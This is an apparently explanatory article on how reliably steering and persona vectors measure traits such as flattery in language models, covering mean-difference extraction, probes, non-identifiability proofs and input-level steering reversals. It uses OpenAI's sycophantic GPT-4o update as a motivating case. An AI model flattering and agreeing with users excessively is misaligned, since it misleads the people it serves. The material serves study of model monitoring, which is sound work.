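# How reliable are trait measurements made with steering and persona vectors?

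## How a trait is read from a model's activations

A trait reading is a score for how strongly a language model shows a character trait such as flattery, cruelty or humor. Researchers compute it from the model's activations, the numbers inside the model while it runs. The method relies on evidence that many behaviors correspond, at least roughly, to directions in a model's internal state. For example, shifting the state one way along the direction for flattery makes the model's text more flattering, and shifting it the other way usually makes the text less so. Researchers call these directions steering vectors, or persona vectors when they represent character traits, and use them both to change a model's behavior and to measure it.

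A developer might want such a measurement after an update that seems to have changed a chatbot's manner. For example, on April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT‑4o in ChatGPT. By that Sunday, the company could see that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday, April 28. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the checks before launch. Automated tests of behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, and the company launched the update.

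Those checks all relied on the model's answers or its users' reactions. Looking inside a model requires access to its weights, the learned parameters that define it, because a chat window doesn't show the model's internal numbers. OpenAI could examine GPT‑4o this way, but its customers could not. Most published work is therefore on models whose weights anyone can download. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) describe their procedure in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* as applying to any such model.

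### Activations and the mean difference

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters, has 28 layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called the activation, which has a few thousand entries in models of this size. Each layer adds its output to the list it received, and this running total is called the residual stream.

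An activation is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The difference between two activations is then an arrow from one point to the other. Researchers look for arrows because they rarely find a single entry that stands for a trait. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn explain in *Neural Transparency* (2025) that models appear to encode more features than an activation has entries, so each feature is spread over many entries, which it shares with other features.

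The usual way to find an arrow for a trait starts from contrastive pairs: two inputs or responses that differ in whether they show the trait. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions with two possible answers, one that matched the trait and one that did not. They ran the model on each question with each answer in turn and recorded the activation at the answer's token. Write $x$ for a question, $y_+$ and $y_-$ for the matching and non-matching answers, $a_L$ for the activation at layer $L$, and $D$ for the set of questions. The steering vector is the average difference:

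$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-) \in D} \left[ a_L(x, y_+) - a_L(x, y_-) \right]$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two sides share, such as the topic of the question, and the averaging shrinks differences that occur by chance in individual pairs. Any consistent difference remains, whether or not it is related to the trait. If the matching answer had always been labeled A, the vector would have been partly a direction for the letter A. Tan and colleagues shuffled the letters to prevent this.

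### Steering and reading

Researchers then use the vector in two ways. The first is steering, in which they add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ should bring out the trait and a negative one should suppress it. Tan and colleagues add the vector at the last token only, while Zeng and colleagues add it every time the model computes a new token. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, first rescale the vector to the typical size of the model's activations, so that a given strength means the same fraction of that size across models.

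In reading, researchers leave the model alone and project its activations onto the vector. The trait reading of an activation $a$ is

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $a \cdot v$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of the vector. The score measures how far the activation extends in the vector's direction.

Suppose activations had only two entries, and a model's activations averaged (5, 6) on flattering responses and (2, 2) on frank ones. The vector is the difference, (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. On a set of test questions, the old version of the chatbot averages (3, 2), which gives a reading of (3×3 + 2×4)/5 = 17/5 = 3.4. The updated version averages (4, 4) on the same questions, so its reading is (4×3 + 4×4)/5 = 28/5 = 5.6. These readings are hard to interpret without reference points. The frank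 examples have an average reading of 2.8 and the flattering ones 7.8, so the update moved the chatbot from about an eighth to a little over half of the way from frank to flattering.

The reading also doesn't change when the average activation moves at right angles to the vector. If the update had moved the average from (3, 2) to (7, −1), a far larger move, the reading would still be 3.4. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ adds (3, 4) to the activation, which raises the reading at that layer by exactly 5 whether or not the text that follows is more flattering.

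### The persona-vector recipe

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Researchers build it from the model's own responses under instructions that bring the trait out and instructions that suppress it. Zeng and colleagues trace the method to 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, and several groups have since applied it with their own changes. The extraction recipe is the choice of prompts, questions, judge, layer and token positions.

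In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) wanted a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B to study how the model plays economic games. They first described the trait in one sentence as responses that stress benefiting other people, often through personal sacrifice, with nothing expected in return. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then generated 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving and helping coworkers.

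Sun and Zhang then combined each of their 50 questions with ten prefixes, five instructing the model to be altruistic and five instructing it not to be, which made 500 prompts. One altruistic prefix tells the model to emphasize helping others even at personal sacrifice, and its counterpart tells the model to put self-interest first and avoid suggesting sacrifices that bring no clear personal advantage. Karny and colleagues built eight vectors for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, including one for sycophancy, using five pairs of instructions and 40 questions, for 400 responses per trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers 240 traits, with 2,400 responses on each side of every trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), Feng, Zhao and colleagues generated 40 questions per trait and kept half of them out of the extraction so that they could test each vector on questions not used to build it.

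A model does not always follow the instruction, so another language model, the judge, rates each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Sun and Zhang used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and kept a pair of responses only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who built vectors for a model at successive stages of its training, also had the judge score coherence, because a model early in training often produces text too garbled to include in an average. The method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) discards refusals.

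This filter matters more for some traits than for others. Karny and colleagues suspect that higher refusal rates on safety-related traits left them with fewer usable examples and less faithful vectors. Zeng and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any responses when instructed to be evil, so one side of the contrast was empty and the vector could not be computed.

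For the responses that survived, Sun and Zhang fed the finished text back through the model, recorded the activations at every layer and averaged them over the response's tokens, which gave one list of numbers per layer for each response. *Persona Matters* (2026) also describes averaging over the prompt's tokens, or using only the prompt's last token, though its experiments use the response average. Averaging over only the response leaves out the instruction's tokens, which often name the trait outright, but the instruction can still influence the result. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, for instance, runs the model on the instruction, question and response together, so the response's activations can still reflect the instruction to act a certain way.

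The vector is then the mean difference again, this time over the set $S$ of surviving pairs, with $P_i$ and $N_i$ for the averaged activations of the altruistic and self-interested responses:

$$x^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \left( P_i^{(\ell)} - N_i^{(\ell)} \right)$$

This gives one vector for each layer $\ell$, so researchers have to choose a layer. Sun and Zhang chose layer 20, where they found the effects stable and easy to interpret. Feng and colleagues chose the same layer on stronger evidence. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten personality vectors at five different layers and had a judge score the results. The average score was 71.4 at layer 20, against 56.9 at layer 15 and 56.7 at layer 25. Layer 20's advantage is less general than these averages suggest, because one trait, carelessness, accounts for nearly half of its lead over layer 25. Carelessness scored 84.4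 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues chose the layer where the vector could best measure a trait. They had a model write system prompts (the standing instructions that set up a chatbot) for an assistant that would show the trait at a level from 1 to 5, and picked the layer whose readings best followed the requested level. *PERSONA* instead uses the layer where the vector best steers the model. Both methods selected layer 20, though in different models. *Persona Matters* doesn't test for the best layer and uses one about halfway through the model.

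A developer who has a trait vector must also choose which activations to project onto it. Sun and Zhang average over the response, so their reading describes text the model has already produced. Karny and colleagues project the activation at the last token of the system prompt, before the chatbot has responded, and use the result to predict its behavior. They noticed that shorter prompts gave readings of larger magnitude than longer prompts with the same meaning, and that only complete, properly punctuated sentences gave stable readings. Because wording can affect the readings, the natural way to test the suspected update is to run the same questions through both versions of the model and compare the average readings.

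### Behavioral evaluations and probes

The developer can instead run a behavioral evaluation, in which a rule, a person or another model scores the trait based on what the developer's model says or does. For sycophancy, simulated users could state false opinions, and the score would be how often the chatbot agrees. This needs no access to the weights. Sun and Zhang ran two kinds of behavioral evaluation alongside their projections. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response for altruism, and they also recorded the decision in it, such as how many of 100 dollars the model gave away. Prefixes that encouraged altruism raised both the ratings and the projections. However, the same judge had picked the responses from which they built the vector, which weakens this agreement as evidence. Sun and Zhang acknowledge this risk of circularity.

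Researchers can also get a score from activations by training a probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect a property from labeled examples. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes on several parts of a model to predict sycophantic behavior, and took high accuracy as a sign that a part carries information about it. A linear probe also gives a direction, which is read with the same kind of projection. A mean-difference vector depends only on the averages of the two groups, while training a probe adjusts the direction to separate the individual examples as well as possible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this can separate the groups better when their averages are a poor guide. Karny and colleagues preferred persona vectors because a probe needs more data and a training run.

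The angle between the two directions depends on the trait and the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For compassion, the average across layers was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. The two groups of examples also overlapped most for honesty in Qwen.

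*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains the gap with a formula for the probe direction, $w \propto \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two groups' mean activations and $\Sigma$ describes how activations scatter within each group. In effect, $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight on entries that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the trait. If both groups follow bell curves with the same scatter, no other score has a higher AUROC than the one from this direction. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

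If the two entries in the chatbot example vary independently within each group, with variances of 9 and 1, the probe direction is the mean difference with each entry divided by its variance, so (3, 4) becomes (3/9, 4/1), or about (0.33, 4). With bell-curve scatter, the mean-difference vector would have an AUROC of about 0.96 and the probe about 0.998, so either would look like an excellent detector of flattery. They give different results for the update that moved the average from (3, 2) to (7, −1). The mean-difference reading stays at 3.4, while the probe's score falls from 9 to about −1.7, well below the 8.7 of the frank examples. A developer using the persona vector would report no change, while one using the probe would report that the chatbot had become much franker.

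## Why a vector that steers a trait may not measure it

The persona vector and the probe give different results for the chatbot update, and repeating either measurement would not settle which is right. Repetition tests reliability, which is how closely repeated measurements agree when researchers change something that should not matter. The disagreement is about validity, which is how far a score tracks the trait it is named after.

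Both terms come from psychological testing, which has a standard formula for reliability. Suppose a researcher reads flattery in many chatbots and repeats each reading with fresh sets of questions. Write $\sigma_T^2$ for the variance between chatbots once the choice of questions averages out, and $\sigma_E^2$ for the variance among repeated readings of one chatbot. Then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

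If the variance is 4 between chatbots and 1 between questions, the reliability is 0.8, meaning 80% of the spread in readings comes from the chatbots. Validity is harder to calculate because nobody can observe the trait directly. Researchers usually estimate it as the correlation between the reading and another score for the same trait, such as a behavioral evaluation. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, that correlation cannot exceed the square root of the reading's reliability, which is about 0.89 here. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because a vector that picked up response length instead of flattery could give the same reading every time and still be useless for detecting flattery.

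Three properties of a trait vector are easy to confuse: consistent steering, repeatable readings, and readings that track the model's behavior. Steering is consistent if adding the vector moves behavior the intended way on nearly every input. Tan and colleagues found that for every behavior they evaluated, the effect varied widely across inputs and reversed on some. This doesn't show that readings are unstable, because taking a reading doesn't involve steering the model. Even if readings are repeatable, only a comparison with behavior can show whether they track it.

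A reading can change with the input, the response (models choose their words partly at random), the extraction recipe, the layer and the model version. A reliable reading of a chatbot's flattery should stay about the same when the questions, sampled responses or recipe change. It should also stay about the same across layers, once the researcher has rescaled each reading relative to the frank and flattering averages for its own layer, because raw readings at different layers are on different scales. If the reading rises in a new model version, the chatbot may have become more flattering, or the vector may no longer represent the same thing.

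### From steering to measurement

The usual argument for reading a trait with its steering vector has three steps:

1. Adding the vector to the activations changes how strongly the model shows the trait.
2. So the vector is the model's representation of the trait.
3. So projecting activations onto the vector measures the trait.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested vectors built with seven types of prompt. All seven types had a net effect in the intended direction, although the effect varied a lot between samples, and none clearly did better than the others. If several vectors steer about equally well, their success at steering cannot single out one of them as the model's representation of the trait.

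A short derivation shows why there may be many such vectors. Write $o(h)$ for the scores that the model gives to each possible next token when the activation at the chosen layer is $h$, and $J$ for the Jacobian, the table of how fast each of those scores changes with each entry of $h$. For a small steering strength $\alpha$,

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Now take a direction $n$ that has no effect on the scores, so that $Jn = 0$. Then $J(v + n) = Jv$, and steering with $v + n$ has the same effect as steering with $v$. The readings of an activation $a$ are different, because

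$$a \cdot (v + n) = a \cdot v + a \cdot n$$

Suppose an activation has two entries, one for flattery and one for response length, and the later layers use only the flattery entry. The vectors $v = (1, 0)$ and $v' = (1, 1)$ then steer the model identically, so no steering experiment could tell them apart. But they can give different readings, where a reading is the dot product of the activation and the vector (dividing by the vector's length would only rescale it). On the activation (0, 2), which comes from a long response with no flattery, the reading is 0 with $v$ and 2 with $v'$. If an update makes responses longer and moves the average activation from (0, 2) to (0, 5), a developer using $v'$ would see the reading rise from 2 to 5 and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become more flattering.

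An extraction recipe can easily produce $v'$. If the flattering responses tend to be longer than the frank ones, the mean difference includes length.

### The non-identifiability result

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove that for any steering vector, infinitely many others that are not just rescaled copies of it have the same effect on the outputs. Their proof applies to a researcher who can read and change the activations at one layer and see the outputs, which is the usual position of someone building a persona vector. The vector is therefore not identifiable, meaning that these observations cannot single it out.

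The proposition assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for the Jacobian to exist, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering has at least some effect. It relies on the linear approximation above, so it covers only small pushes. The proof also requires the Jacobian to have a null space, a set of directions $n$ with $Jn = 0$. Venkatesh and Kurapath support this condition by observing that outputs usually depend on far fewer directions than an activation has entries.

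Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this dependence with the Jacobian on four models of seven to nine billion parameters. They counted the effective number of directions to which the output was sensitive, giving less weight to weaker ones. The median was between 23 and 47, or about 1% of the activation's dimensions, which suggests that many directions could be like $n$. However, the sensitive directions changed with the context, while the proof assumes that the null space is the same for every prompt. A direction with no effect on one prompt may affect another, so the exact result applies only to directions that have no effect on any prompt.

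Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They built vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness from 50 contrastive pairs each, added a random direction at right angles to each vector, and had classifiers score the steered text for the trait. They compared these scores with those from the original vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Over ten random directions, the mean d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and they treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. Vectors extracted by finding the direction in which activations vary most also gave similar trait scores, even when they pointed in quite different directions from the originals.

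These experiments are weaker evidence than the proposition suggests. Two vectors that both do very little would also get similar trait scores. When the prompts changed, Cohen's d for truthfulness and agreeableness sometimes reached about 0.7, even on prompts like those used for extraction. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise that widens the spread of scores should make Cohen's d smaller for the same difference in averages.

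They also compared the next-token scores directly, this time adding a direction as long as the steering vector. In Qwen, steering moved the scores by a distance of 44 to 113, depending on the trait, and the added direction moved them by a further 41 to 118. The outputs were therefore clearly different, even where the classifiers gave similar results. But a developer who checks a vector by steering with it and then rating the trait could accept the vector with or without the added direction, even if the two give different readings.

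### Steering vectors and probes are different objects

Even without an inert component, the same list of numbers may not work for both steering a trait and measuring it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a steering vector is a step from one activation to another, while a probe is a rule that turns an activation into a number. Researchers store both as lists of the same length, but rescaling the activations affects them differently.

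Suppose engineers rebuilt the chatbot from the earlier example so that the second entry of its activation was ten times as large and the next layer divided that entry by ten. Its answers would be the same. The mean-difference vector would change from (3, 4) to (3, 40) and would steer as before. But the update that moved the average from (3, 2) to (7, −1) would now move it from (3, 20) to (7, −10), and the reading would fall from 20.2 to −9.4, whereas it stayed at 3.4 in the original chatbot. The probe's weights would change from (0.33, 4) to (0.33, 0.4), so its scores would still be 9 before the update and about −1.7 after it.

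A researcher who reads a trait with a steering vector assumes that the activation's existing scale is the right one for comparing directions, which is a choice of inner product. Yao and colleagues ask researchers to state this choice, but don't claim that it is always wrong. They prove that some common measurements are meaningless inside a model's attention mechanism, where one can rescale the numbers without changing the model's behavior. That rescaling doesn't affect the residual stream, from which researchers usually take persona vectors.

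### Detecting a concept and steering it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a benchmark that scores steering and measurement separately. They tested methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a language model wrote training texts that included it, and the researchers built vectors from 144 examples.

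The detection test measured how well each method's score separated texts that contained the concept from texts that did not, including some that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a vector pushed it toward the concept. A judge model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. The benchmark tuned the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and took the score from the other half.

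The methods included sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break activations into many features, each with its own direction. The table gives the averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
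| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The mean-difference vector and the probe detect the concept equally well, but the vector's steering score is more than twice the probe's. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. None of these methods steered as well as asking for the concept in the prompt, which had a steering score of 0.894.

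For the mean difference, the detection result favors the usual argument, since the vector that steers best among the untrained ones also detects very well. But Wu and colleagues had to test the vector on labeled texts to establish this, because they could not have inferred it from the steering scores. The labeled texts were also fairly easy to separate, as a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Most importantly for persona vectors, Wu and colleagues note that their list of concepts leans toward features of individual tokens and often misses higher-level abstractions, which are closer to character traits.

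The mean difference did much worse as a detector in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, which studied truthfulness and sentiment in three newer models. The paper tested a series of directions, from the probe to the mean difference, on both detection and steering. To compare steering fairly, it adjusted the strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had 0.60 to 0.89, depending on the model and concept. The best steering directions were always closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were. Choosing a vector for its steering would therefore have given a poorer measurement.

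### Directions that track a trait without causing it

In that study, the best detector of truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, so the gap between detecting and steering varies by concept. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls this gap the predict/control discrepancy and lists several earlier reports of it. Its explanation is that a probe can learn from anything that goes along with a concept in its training examples, including things that have no influence on the output. For instance, a flattery probe might respond to exclamation marks, and its readings would be accurate as long as flattering responses had more of them than frank ones.

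A vector can even pass both tests without representing anything that the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens with patching, a method related to steering that replaces an activation's value along one direction with its value from another input. In a simple example, activations have two entries. The first is 1 for inputs with the concept and −1 for inputs without it, but it has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

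The direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ detects the concept perfectly, with readings of about 0.71 when the concept is present and −0.71 when it is absent. Patching the value along $v$ from an input with the concept into an input without it changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second entry is no longer 0, so the output changes as if the concept were present. Steering along $v$ would also change that entry. But the second entry never varies in normal use, and the first entry, which tracks the concept, has no effect on the output.

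Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in real models. One was in an MLP layer, a part of the network that processes each token separately, on a task that depends on the position of names in a sentence. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer changed it by only 8%. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, which is reassuring for persona vectors, and they identified a direction there that they judged faithful to the model's computation. But *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that patching along this residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

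### When projection works anyway

Some evidence suggests that concepts that are easier to read from a model's activations are often easier to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored 24 families of concepts, such as continents, by how accessible each was to a linear readout of the activations. Concepts with higher scores were easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The scores can help researchers predict which concepts will steer well, but because the study compares different concepts, it doesn't show that readings from a given vector rise and fall with its concept.

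Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the 128 directions to which each model's output was most sensitive for a given concept. These probes were right 90.4% of the time, against 93.8% for unrestricted probes, and they steered much better. So for the 50 concepts they studied, a probe could get most of the information it needed for detection from directions that affect the output.

Defenders of projection can also argue that an inert component $n$ matters only if activations vary along it. If $a \cdot n$ is always 7, every reading is 7 points too high, but the difference between two versions of a chatbot is still correct. Venkatesh and Kurapath's own data may support this argument. They looked for their null space by checking where the activations from 200 prompts varied, and found that Llama's activations varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. They describe the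 remaining dimensions as inert, but these are the dimensions least likely to distort a comparison, because activations barely vary in them. The Jacobian shows which directions have no effect on the output, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that these match the low-variance dimensions.

The reply works well for a randomly chosen $n$, but less well for an $n$ that enters through the extraction recipe. Responses must differ along such an $n$, at least on the extraction questions, or it would have dropped out of the mean difference. If an update changes the chatbot's responses in the same way, the reading will change. A developer who suspects a particular component, such as length, can collect responses that differ in length but not in flattery and check whether the reading changes, but this can rule out only the components the developer thinks to test.

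## How steering effects vary from one input to the next

Developers who test a vector by steering with it usually look at its average effect over many questions. That average can be positive even when the vector moves the model away from the trait on a large share of them. Tan and colleagues, who say they were the first to study the effect on each question separately, found that on several of their datasets the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on close to half of the questions.

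### Measuring the effect on one question

Most of their datasets come from the Model-Written Evaluations, a public collection in which a language model wrote 1,000 questions about each behavior. One dataset covers the belief that no humans are watching. A typical question quotes a statement about working better in secret and asks whether the model would say it. The choices are "(A) No" and "(B) Yes", and B matches the behavior. In other datasets the two choices are full statements.

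The model doesn't have to write a response. It gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. The logit difference compares the letter of the matching answer, $y_+$, with the other letter, $y_-$:

$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

The two letters are equally likely when $m$ is 0, and the matching letter gets about 73% of their combined probability when $m$ is 1. Tan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities because they expected the logit difference to respond more linearly to changes in the activations. Probabilities flatten out near 0% and 100%, so a vector would seem to have little effect on any question where the model already strongly favored one answer.

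They steered the model at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the logit differences. The slope of this line is the steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_\alpha \alpha \, m(\alpha)}{\sum_\alpha \alpha^2}$$

and the denominator is 2 × (0.25 + 1 + 2.25) = 7. A question with a negative slope is an anti-steerable input, because adding more of the vector makes the model less likely to choose the matching answer.

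Suppose a developer tests a sycophancy vector on two questions, one where a user asks about their own poem and one where a user gives an opinion on taxes. For both questions, the matching answer is the one that pleases the user. The table shows invented logit differences at each steering strength.

| Question | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | −2.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
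| Taxes | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.85 | 0.6 |

For the poem, the products of each logit difference and its strength sum to 14.0, so the slope is 14.0/7 = 2.0. For taxes, the sum is −5.6 and the slope is −0.8. Without steering, the pleasing answer has a probability of 73% on both questions. At a strength of 1.5, this rises to 98% for the poem and falls to 43% for taxes.

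The average row rises at every step, so a developer who plotted only the average would conclude that the vector works, though a little weakly. Averaging over a larger test would also hide the problem. If 60% of the questions behaved like the poem and 40% like taxes, the average slope would look even better, at 0.6 × 2.0 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.88.

### Reversals across 40 datasets

Tan and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They used 40 datasets, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite plausible but false answers, and a dataset on sycophancy. They built each vector from 40% of a dataset's questions, used 10% to choose the layer and kept the remaining 50% for testing.

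The slopes varied widely within every behavior, and their distribution depended on how well the behavior steered overall. On a dataset about the model's willingness to accept a new, neutral goal, the median slope was high and most questions were in a single broad cluster around it. Datasets with low medians more often had two clusters, as in the one about preferring small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones. In some cases one of the clusters was below zero, and on many of these datasets almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

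A vector that had nothing to do with the behavior would still change the logits a little, raising the logit difference on about half the questions and lowering it on the rest. So if 50% of a dataset's questions are anti-steerable and the average slope is near zero, the vector failed altogether on that dataset. When 25% are anti-steerable and the average slope is clearly positive, the vector does represent something relevant, but the effect of adding it depends on the question.

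The spread doesn't come from random sampling, because Tan and colleagues read the logits directly instead of sampling text. They also checked whether their choice of layer or range of steering strengths might have produced it. When they repeated the layer search on the datasets that steered worst, the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. Changing the range of strengths left the overall pattern of steerability much the same.

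These conditions also favor steering, because the test questions came from the same dataset as the questions used to build the vector and had the same format. When Tan and colleagues changed the system or user prompt, steering was weaker on average.

### Steerability bias

Tan and colleagues suspected that, on datasets with many reversals, the vectors had captured something other than the behavior. They first checked the answer format by comparing the average slope on questions where the matching answer was A with the average where it was B. In the datasets with Yes and No answers, they also compared questions where the matching answer was Yes with those where it was No. If only the behavior mattered, the two averages in each comparison would be equal.

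Steering effects often differed greatly depending on how the answer matching the trait was labeled. On the dataset about accepting a neutral goal, the model was easier to steer toward the matching answer when that answer was B. On a dataset about the model's self-awareness, it was easier when the answer was A. Across datasets, neither letter had a consistent advantage, but models were generally easier to steer toward Yes than toward No, with many exceptions. Tan and colleagues call this dependence on the answer's label steerability bias.

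A steerability bias differs from the familiar bias in which a model tends to pick a certain letter whatever the question. Suppose a model favors B by 0.7 logits on every question, and B is the matching answer to the poem question. Every entry in the poem row of the table then includes the same extra 0.7, and the slope is 2.0 with or without it. Researchers can correct for a constant preference by subtracting it, but this leaves the slopes unchanged, so it can't remove a steerability bias.

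Tan and colleagues shuffled the answer letters and balanced Yes and No in the same way, but the bias remained. Half of the activation differences include "B minus A" and the other half "A minus B", so the letters' contributions should cancel in the average. However, the slope also depends on how later layers respond to the vector, and balancing the questions used to build the vector doesn't change those layers. They may respond more strongly to the same vector when the matching answer has a particular letter. This is only a possible explanation, because Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause.

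Suppose a vector has such a bias. On every question, each unit of strength moves the logit difference by 0.5 toward the matching answer and also raises the logit of B relative to A by 0.9. The slope is then 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 on questions where B matches and 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 on questions where A matches. In a balanced dataset, the average slope is 0.5, which suggests a modest success, but half of the questions are anti-steerable.

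In this model, the letter explains all the variation between questions, but in the real data it explains only part. Tan and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in slopes the A/B split explained, and how much more the Yes/No split explained after that. The two splits accounted for a large share of the variance in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. Tan and colleagues think models probably have other steerability biases that nobody has identified. Letters were easy to test because every question has a label for them. A bias toward a certain topic or tone, for example, would be harder to find because a researcher would have to think of it first.

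### A second count on Llama 2

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (written in 2025, posted in 2026), repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-Chat with 36 datasets from the same collection. He used 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. Steering moved the logit difference the wrong way on about a third of all test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Even on the six datasets where steering worked best, it was between 9.5% and 22.5%.

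Braun's definition of an anti-steerable input differs slightly from that of Tan and colleagues. He counted a question as anti-steerable if its logit difference was lower at a strength of 1 than without steering. Suppose the logit difference on some question rises from −2 to 1 as the strength goes from −1.5 to 0, then falls to 0.7 at a strength of 1 and 0.5 at 1.5. The fitted slope is positive, so Tan and colleagues would count the question as steerable, while Braun would count it as anti-steerable. His definition suits a developer who only wants to add a trait, because it ignores what happens at negative strengths. Despite the different definitions, the two sets of percentages are close enough to support each other.

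Braun also built vectors with seven types of prompt and compared their effects. For many pairs of prompt types, the two vectors tended to steer well on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8. Their effects on individual questions were much less correlated, and for some pairs the correlation was negative. Which questions go the wrong way therefore depends partly on the vector, so a developer who removed the anti-steerable questions for one vector could still find others with a vector from a new extraction recipe.

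The thesis strengthens the evidence that the original result is correct for Llama 2, but it adds little evidence about other models because its model and questions overlap so much with those of Tan and colleagues.

### Newer models and free text

Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 date from 2023 and early 2024, and both are small by current standards. The questions also allow only two answers, while chatbot users read whole responses. Tan and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They defend the format by citing earlier work in which multiple-choice scores generally agreed with scores for free text, and they found that A and B were consistently the two tokens with the highest logits. They also compared their two models with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b. Datasets that steered well on average in one model tended to steer well in the others, so the differences between behaviors are not limited to small models.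 Because this comparison uses averages, it doesn't show whether individual questions reverse as often in the 70-billion-parameter model.

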